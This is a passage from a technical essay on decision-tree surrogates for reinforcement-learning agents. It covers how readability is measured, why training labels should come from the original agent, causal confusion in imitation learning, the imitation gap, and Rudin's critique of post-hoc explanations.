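The 2026 tree first tests feature 13, which has no value in any of the questions, while the October 2025 tree first tests feature 12, which has a value in all four. A reader can answer the second question by following the path that Qian and Zhao trace in their text. Feature 12 (6,892.513), feature 4 (765.015) and feature 2 (6,187.522) are each below their thresholds, so the tree outputs action 7.

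The simplest explanation is that Qian and colleagues reused the questions from the first study. If participants also saw the first study's tree, the larger study evaluated a surrogate fitted to 36 boundary points and provides no direct evidence about trees fitted to every visited state. Participants may instead have seen the new tree with new questions, in which case only the list in the appendix is out of date. The published charts don't show which explanation is correct.

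### Readability in seconds and bytes

Both papers credit the tracing task to Kohler and colleagues, whose own evaluation used no participants because user studies are expensive and their results depend on who takes part and on the application. Kohler and colleagues instead ran each policy on a computer and measured how long it took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand. They also measured the policy's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading all of it.

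A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests but uses only six of them for each decision, whereas a linear policy uses all its weights every time.

Raw timings would mostly reflect the software. A network can run as a few fast array operations, while a tree may run as a slow chain of comparisons. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy first, which means rewriting it as plain Python that carries out one operation after another. A linear policy for MountainCar, with $x$ for position and $v$ for velocity, unfolds into this:

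```
left   =  0.969*x - 30.830*v + 0.575
coast  = -0.205*x + 22.592*v - 0.630
right  = -0.763*x +  8.237*v + 0.054
choose the action with the highest number
```

The programs then ran for 100 episodes on identical processors. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had, which contradicts user studies in which people found larger trees harder to read.

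The comparison covered 15 kinds of surrogate: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes, and networks in four sizes, the smallest with two layers of two units. About 35,000 of the roughly 40,000 fitted policies were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by decision time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. This matches the warning about deep trees, and a claim that one surrogate is "more interpretable" than another is therefore incomplete unless it states the measure.

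No type of surrogate offered the best combination of readability and return on every task; a small network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. Up to a point, simplifying the policy on LunarLander did not reduce its return. On Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation on Pong, making a policy less able to fit accidental details of its training data.

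The number of features mattered most. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong (20 features) and the running-robot task HalfCheetah (17), but none solved Seaquest (180). Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the readability scores from properties of each task. The number of features accounted for 81% of the model's total importance score for decision time and 36% for policy size. These percentages are based on only 16 tasks, so the exact values deserve little weight.

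As a further check, they compared their readability scores with the time a solver needs to prove properties of a policy, for instance that no state within given limits leads to a certain action. They generated 500 random questions for each robot task. Proofs took less time for neural networks with higher readability scores. They left out trees, which need different solver software, so the results can't be used to compare trees with networks.

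Measures of a policy's size and speed are easy to compute and repeat, but they don't compare the policy with the agent. A policy that always pushes left is small and fast, so it would score very well whatever the agent does. The scores are therefore useful only alongside fidelity or return. They also don't account for what the features mean, so a test on an unnamed Atari feature scores the same as a test on a lander's descent speed.

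## Why the labels should come from the original agent

A policy that always pushes left is easy to read, but it describes only an agent that always pushes left. The case for taking labels from the agent rests on this difference between a readable policy and a description, and it has three premises:

1. The surrogate's purpose is to describe one particular agent.
2. It can do so only if its training labels are that agent's outputs.
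3. Labels from other sources can differ from those outputs.

It follows that the labels should come from the agent.

The second premise holds because the table is the fitting program's only source of information about the agent. Suppose a human expert labels a fixed set of states. Replacing the agent with one that behaves quite differently would then leave the labels, and therefore the fitted tree, unchanged, even though the same tree can't accurately describe both agents.

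### Five sources that can disagree with the agent

Labels inferred from cluster membership can be wrong. On MsPacman, SILVER's clusters would have given the wrong label for at least 10 of 36 boundary points.

Another reason to take labels from the original agent is that recorded actions can be noisy. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train agents whose action values are sums of weighted if-then rules. Their replay buffer doesn't mark which actions were random exploration, so a tree later fitted to it would be fitted partly to random actions.

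Labels can also come from a different agent trained on the same task. In one task used by Vos and Verwer (2024), a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid in which each cell has its own chance of making the robot disappear. Their PPO agents averaged a return of 53.20, and their DQNs averaged 0.00. A tree fitted to a PPO agent's labels might show how to cross the grid, but it would not show why a DQN fails.

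Human knowledge differs from the agent's behaviour wherever the agent has failed to learn something. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from agents that played versions of Pac-Man. One rule was to go north if the nearest pellet is north, a certain ghost is west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. A person knows that the game works the same way in every direction, so Tappler and colleagues rotated such rules to cover the other directions and forced the agent to obey them. Some of the rotated rules raised the agent's reward, so the agent must have been choosing other actions in some of the states they cover. A person who labelled those states by symmetry would have given labels that differ from the agent's actions.

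The last source of labels is an optimal solution. For small tasks, a program can compute the best action in every state by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. On the slippery 12-by-12 maze, a DQN scored 0.64 on average in the 2024 experiments, so the optimal solution must score at least about that much. The PPO agents scored 0.01. A tree fitted to optimal labels would therefore describe a way through the maze that the PPO agents never found.

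Recorded actions will do just as well as fresh queries if the agent is deterministic and didn't explore.

### Readable policies that don't imitate anyone

The first premise fails if the surrogate will replace the agent. The surrogate's return then matters more than how closely it matches the agent, so it may be better to skip the labels and optimise the tree for return.

In 2023, Vos and Verwer did this for tasks small enough to write down completely, with every state and the probability of every transition. Their method, OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees), represents a policy by numbers $x_{s,a}$ that measure how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, the policy's return is $\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$. The numbers have to balance in every state:

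$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s', a)\, x_{s',a}.$$

The left side counts departures from $s$, and the right side counts episodes that start there, with probability $p_0(s)$, plus discounted arrivals from other states. Yes-or-no variables encode the feature and threshold of each test in the tree and the action at each leaf. Further constraints set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless $s$ reaches a leaf with action $a$. A standard solver searches for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no better tree of that size exists.

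Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 tasks, allowing at most seven tests per tree and two hours per run. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the optimal one. These are some of the results:

| Task | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery maze, 4 by 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Slippery maze, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
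| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT scored higher on eight of the 13 tasks, equally on three and lower on two. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven. Two hours weren't enough for the search on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states.

Vos and Verwer gave VIPER a perfect teacher, the action values from value iteration, so a bad teacher can't explain the gaps. On the large maze, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side, so VIPER's tree used leaves on that side. The tree's own policy never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

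The XOR result probably has another cause, which is that the tree learner picks one split at a time. The correct action in XOR depends on whether two features lie on the same side of their thresholds, so no single split makes the labels more uniform, and the learner has no basis for choosing one. A better tree learner might do well with the same labels.

The experiment also included dtcontrol, which builds a tree that reproduces a policy exactly. For the three-dimensional grid, dtcontrol's tree had 68 tests, while OMDT's tree earned the same return with seven. A good controller can therefore be much smaller than an exact copy of another good controller, which is a strong reason not to require a tree to copy an existing policy when only return matters.

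Most tasks don't come with a complete model, but Vos and Verwer's 2024 method for training trees directly, DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), doesn't need one. Each leaf of the tree holds a probability for every action. DTPO estimates which of the tree's actions turned out better or worse than expected, shifts the probabilities accordingly, and fits the next tree to them. When training ends, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

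VIPER's trees had the higher average return on ten of the 17 tasks in that comparison, and the directly trained trees on the other seven. The quality of the DQN that VIPER copied seems to have determined which trees did better on many of the tasks. On the three-dimensional grid, the DQNs and VIPER's trees earned no reward, while the directly trained trees earned 49.30. On a pendulum task that the DQNs had mastered, VIPER's trees averaged −207 and the directly trained trees −628.

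Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found a way to train trees by gradient descent, like networks. Their method, SYMPOL, passes each test through a smooth curve and rounds the result to 0 or 1, so the tree always takes one branch. When the program works out how to change the thresholds, it ignores the rounding. They compared SYMPOL with trees that imitated a neural network in a DAgger-like loop:

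| Task | Network | Imitating tree, depth 5 | Imitating tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

Each figure averages 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. SYMPOL's trees had about 51 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the imitating trees.

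SYMPOL's advantage is large on Pendulum and LunarLander and small or absent elsewhere, but none of these trees performs well enough to land a real spacecraft. Imitation can score above −150 on LunarLander, since the oblique trees of Engelhardt and colleagues solved it that way, but those trees test weighted sums, which are harder to read than tests on single variables. Where the network outperforms the trees by this much, it will probably stay in use, and people will still need a description of it.

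A tree trained directly on the task can't explain how a separate, unreadable policy behaves. A case study by Marton and colleagues, meant to show the value of readable policies, illustrates this. They used a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. SYMPOL's tree solved the task, but reading it showed that it only kept an empty cell on its left and avoided stepping into lava. It had learned to follow the wall, and it got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal or the lava. Their unreadable policies got stuck too, but finding that out required testing those policies, because the tree is no evidence of how they behave.

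Marton and colleagues object that people who read an imitating tree can't be sure they are reading the policy that training produced. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise presents avoiding this mismatch as SYMPOL's main advantage. The mismatch is real, but they measure it by return, and equal returns don't show that two policies are alike. They divide the difference in average return between the trained policy and the readable one by the spread of the returns, which gives 3.4 for imitating trees of depth 5 and about 0 for SYMPOL.

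### Right actions for the wrong reasons

The second premise holds as a claim about what a description of the agent needs. It does not imply that a surrogate fitted to the agent's labels chooses actions in the same way as the agent.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to drive by imitation. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well, but the light is an effect of braking and not a cause.

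Some invented numbers show how well it can fit. Suppose an agent drives for 1,000 steps and stops for a pedestrian ten times, for 20 steps each. The light comes on one step after braking starts and goes off one step after it ends:

| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Agent's action | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | brake | 190 |
| yes | off | brake | 10 |
| no | on | drive | 10 |
| no | off | drive | 790 |

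The surrogate "brake if the light is on" was trained only on labels from the agent, all of them correct. It agrees with the agent in 980 of the 1,000 rows, so its fidelity is 98%, compared with 80% for a policy that always drives. When the surrogate is in control, the light is off at first, so it doesn't brake. The light therefore never comes on, and the surrogate runs over every pedestrian.

A tree that tested for the pedestrian would fit even better, but recognising a pedestrian might take ten tests on camera features, while checking the light takes only one. Small trees are therefore especially likely to use a feature that is easy to test but merely accompanies the action.

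De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by adding the previous action to the imitator's input in MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out recordings of the expert, but those given the previous action needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others, or never did. On Pong, the extra information lowered both the error on held-out data and the reward. They report the same pattern from an earlier driving study, in which a program that was also given the car's recent path predicted the expert better but had about twice as many collisions.

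*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simplified settings with the misleading feature added by hand. It also argues that the problem is widespread where an imitator sees past observations, because those observations often reveal the previous action. A controller that brakes now was usually braking a moment ago, so the imitator can predict the next action well by repeating the last one.

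### Changing one feature and asking again

When the agent is a network, we can directly test whether the surrogate follows the same rule by querying both on altered rows. If we switch the dashboard light off in the 190 rows with a pedestrian and a lit dashboard, and change nothing else, the agent still brakes in all 190, but the surrogate now drives on. If we switch the light on in the 790 rows with an empty road, the agent still drives, but the surrogate brakes. The two agreed on 98% of the original rows but on none of these 980 altered rows.

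The altered rows can also go into the training table, with the agent's new actions as labels. The light then no longer predicts braking, so a tree learner gains nothing by splitting on it. Recorded trajectories can't supply these rows, because the light nearly always matches the braking there. Getting these rows is a better reason to query the agent than reducing label noise. As with any made-up state, though, the altered combination may never have appeared in the agent's training.

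De Haan and colleagues automate the search for misleading features. For a state with $n$ features, they consider all $2^n$ subsets of features the imitator may use. They train a single network on randomly chosen subsets, with the other features set to zero, so that it can act as the policy for any subset. They then run these policies, pick out the states where they disagree most, and query the expert there. Finally, they choose the subset whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

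On MountainCar and the hopping robot, using the expert's answers to choose the subset found the true causes of the expert's actions. DAgger, whose surrogates also reach states that break the misleading pattern, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the robot to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, the expert's answers didn't help. Choosing the subset by the reward its policy earned worked better, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. But if the surrogate is meant to describe the expert, choosing by reward can favour a policy that plays better over one that matches the expert more closely.

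Changing the starting conditions can help when nobody can query the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses different initial states to find features that accompany the expert's actions without influencing them, and hides these features from the imitator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on cart-pole and a reaching task.

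### When the agent sees more than the surrogate

Causal confusion arises when the surrogate's inputs include a feature it shouldn't use. The opposite problem arises when the agent reacts to something that is missing from the surrogate's inputs. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) illustrates this problem with a room that has several doors.

Suppose there are four doors. The first hides a reward of 1, but opening it requires a long code. One of the other three, chosen at random in each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the remaining two each give a reward of $-2$. An agent that can see behind the doors always opens the right one and earns 2. An imitator that can't see behind them learns from the agent's labels that each of the three unlocked doors is right a third of the time. If it picks among them at random, it earns $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 = -2/3$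 on average. Entering the code would earn it 1, but the agent never does that, so the imitator can't learn to do it from the labels.

Weihs and colleagues prove the general rule. If $x(s)$ stands for the features the surrogate sees, and the surrogate can take any form, the best fit under logarithmic loss is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s) \,\big|\, x(s) = x\bigr].$$

The surrogate learns the average of the agent's behaviour over all the states it can't tell apart, which can be a policy that no sensible agent would follow. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and only the agent can see which end. Say the corridor runs from −10 to 10, both the agent and the imitator start at 0, and the imitator can see one cell ahead. The agent reaches the goal in 10 steps. The imitator moves left or right at random until it can see an end, then goes to the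 goal. These two stages take an average of 81 and 10 steps. Walking to one end and turning round if necessary would take an average of 19 steps in total.

A deterministic tree can't even represent the average, and has to settle for the agent's most common action among the states that look alike. This puts a ceiling on fidelity. If $d(x)$ is the share of states whose visible features are $x$, then

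$$F_d \le \sum_x d(x)\, \max_a P\bigl(\pi(s) = a \mid x(s) = x\bigr).$$

For example, suppose the agent again follows the rule "push right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$", with states spread evenly over angles up to 0.2 radians and turning speeds up to 1 radian per second in both directions, but the surrogate sees only the angle. The agent pushes right 80% of the time at an angle of 0.2 and half the time at 0. The best surrogate pushes right whenever the pole leans right, which matches the agent in 65% of states on average, and more correct labels won't improve it. Someone reading this surrogate would also wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the turning speed.

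The Atari surrogates of Qian and colleagues will have the same trouble if their 16 computed features leave out something the agent reacts to. One check is to group states with nearly equal features and count how often the agent's actions differ within a group. Frequent differences mean that the features are missing something or that the groups are too coarse.

The known remedies for a surrogate that lacks some of the agent's features mostly suit people who want a controller. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary imitator that sees only what the student sees. The student imitates the teacher where this imitator confidently reproduces the teacher's action, and learns from reward elsewhere. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) instead changes the teacher, reducing its reward for actions the student can't reproduce. Neither method describes the original agent, because the first lets the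 student act differently and the second trains a different agent. Describing an existing agent requires giving the surrogate the missing features or stating which ones it lacks.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks it is a mistake to explain black box models with surrogates where decisions deeply affect people's lives. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate with 90% agreement gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person who can't tell which ones has no grounds for trusting either model.

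She also objects that a surrogate can match the original model's predictions while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The brake light example has the same problem, but outsiders can't change one input to COMPAS and run it again, because it is proprietary.

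Her alternative is to build a readable model from the start. She reports that a three-rule list using only age and the number of past crimes predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

This is hard to dispute as advice about what to deploy, and OMDT's results support it for small control tasks. In eight of the 13 tasks, a tree with at most seven tests came close to the optimal policy. But Rudin's evidence comes mainly from predictions on structured data with meaningful features. In LunarLander, the best readable tree that Marton and colleagues found scored about 300 points less than the network, and for agents that play from images, the features themselves are unreadable. Her proposal also doesn't help an auditor who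 has to examine an agent somebody else has already deployed.

The best reply to the 90% argument is that anyone who can query the agent can tell which decisions the surrogate gets wrong. They can run both policies on any state and discard the surrogate's explanation if the two choose different actions. They still have no explanation for the 10% of decisions the surrogate gets wrong.

This reply covers only actions. In most of the brake-light rows, the two policies choose the same action, but the account is still false. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which seems right for surrogate policies. It is a true summary that "in these states, the agent brakes when the light is on, with 2% exceptions." Testing the further claim that the agent brakes because the light is on requires altered states.

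Without the agent's labels, there is no reason to expect a surrogate to describe the agent faithfully. A tree trained on reward or on human advice might happen to behave like the agent, but confirming this would require comparing its outputs with the agent's. Agent labels aren't sufficient, though, since the surrogate that never brakes was trained only on them. A faithful description also needs training states that separate what the agent reacts to from what usually occurs with it, features that include what the agent reacts to, and a surrogate large enough to represent the agent's policy.
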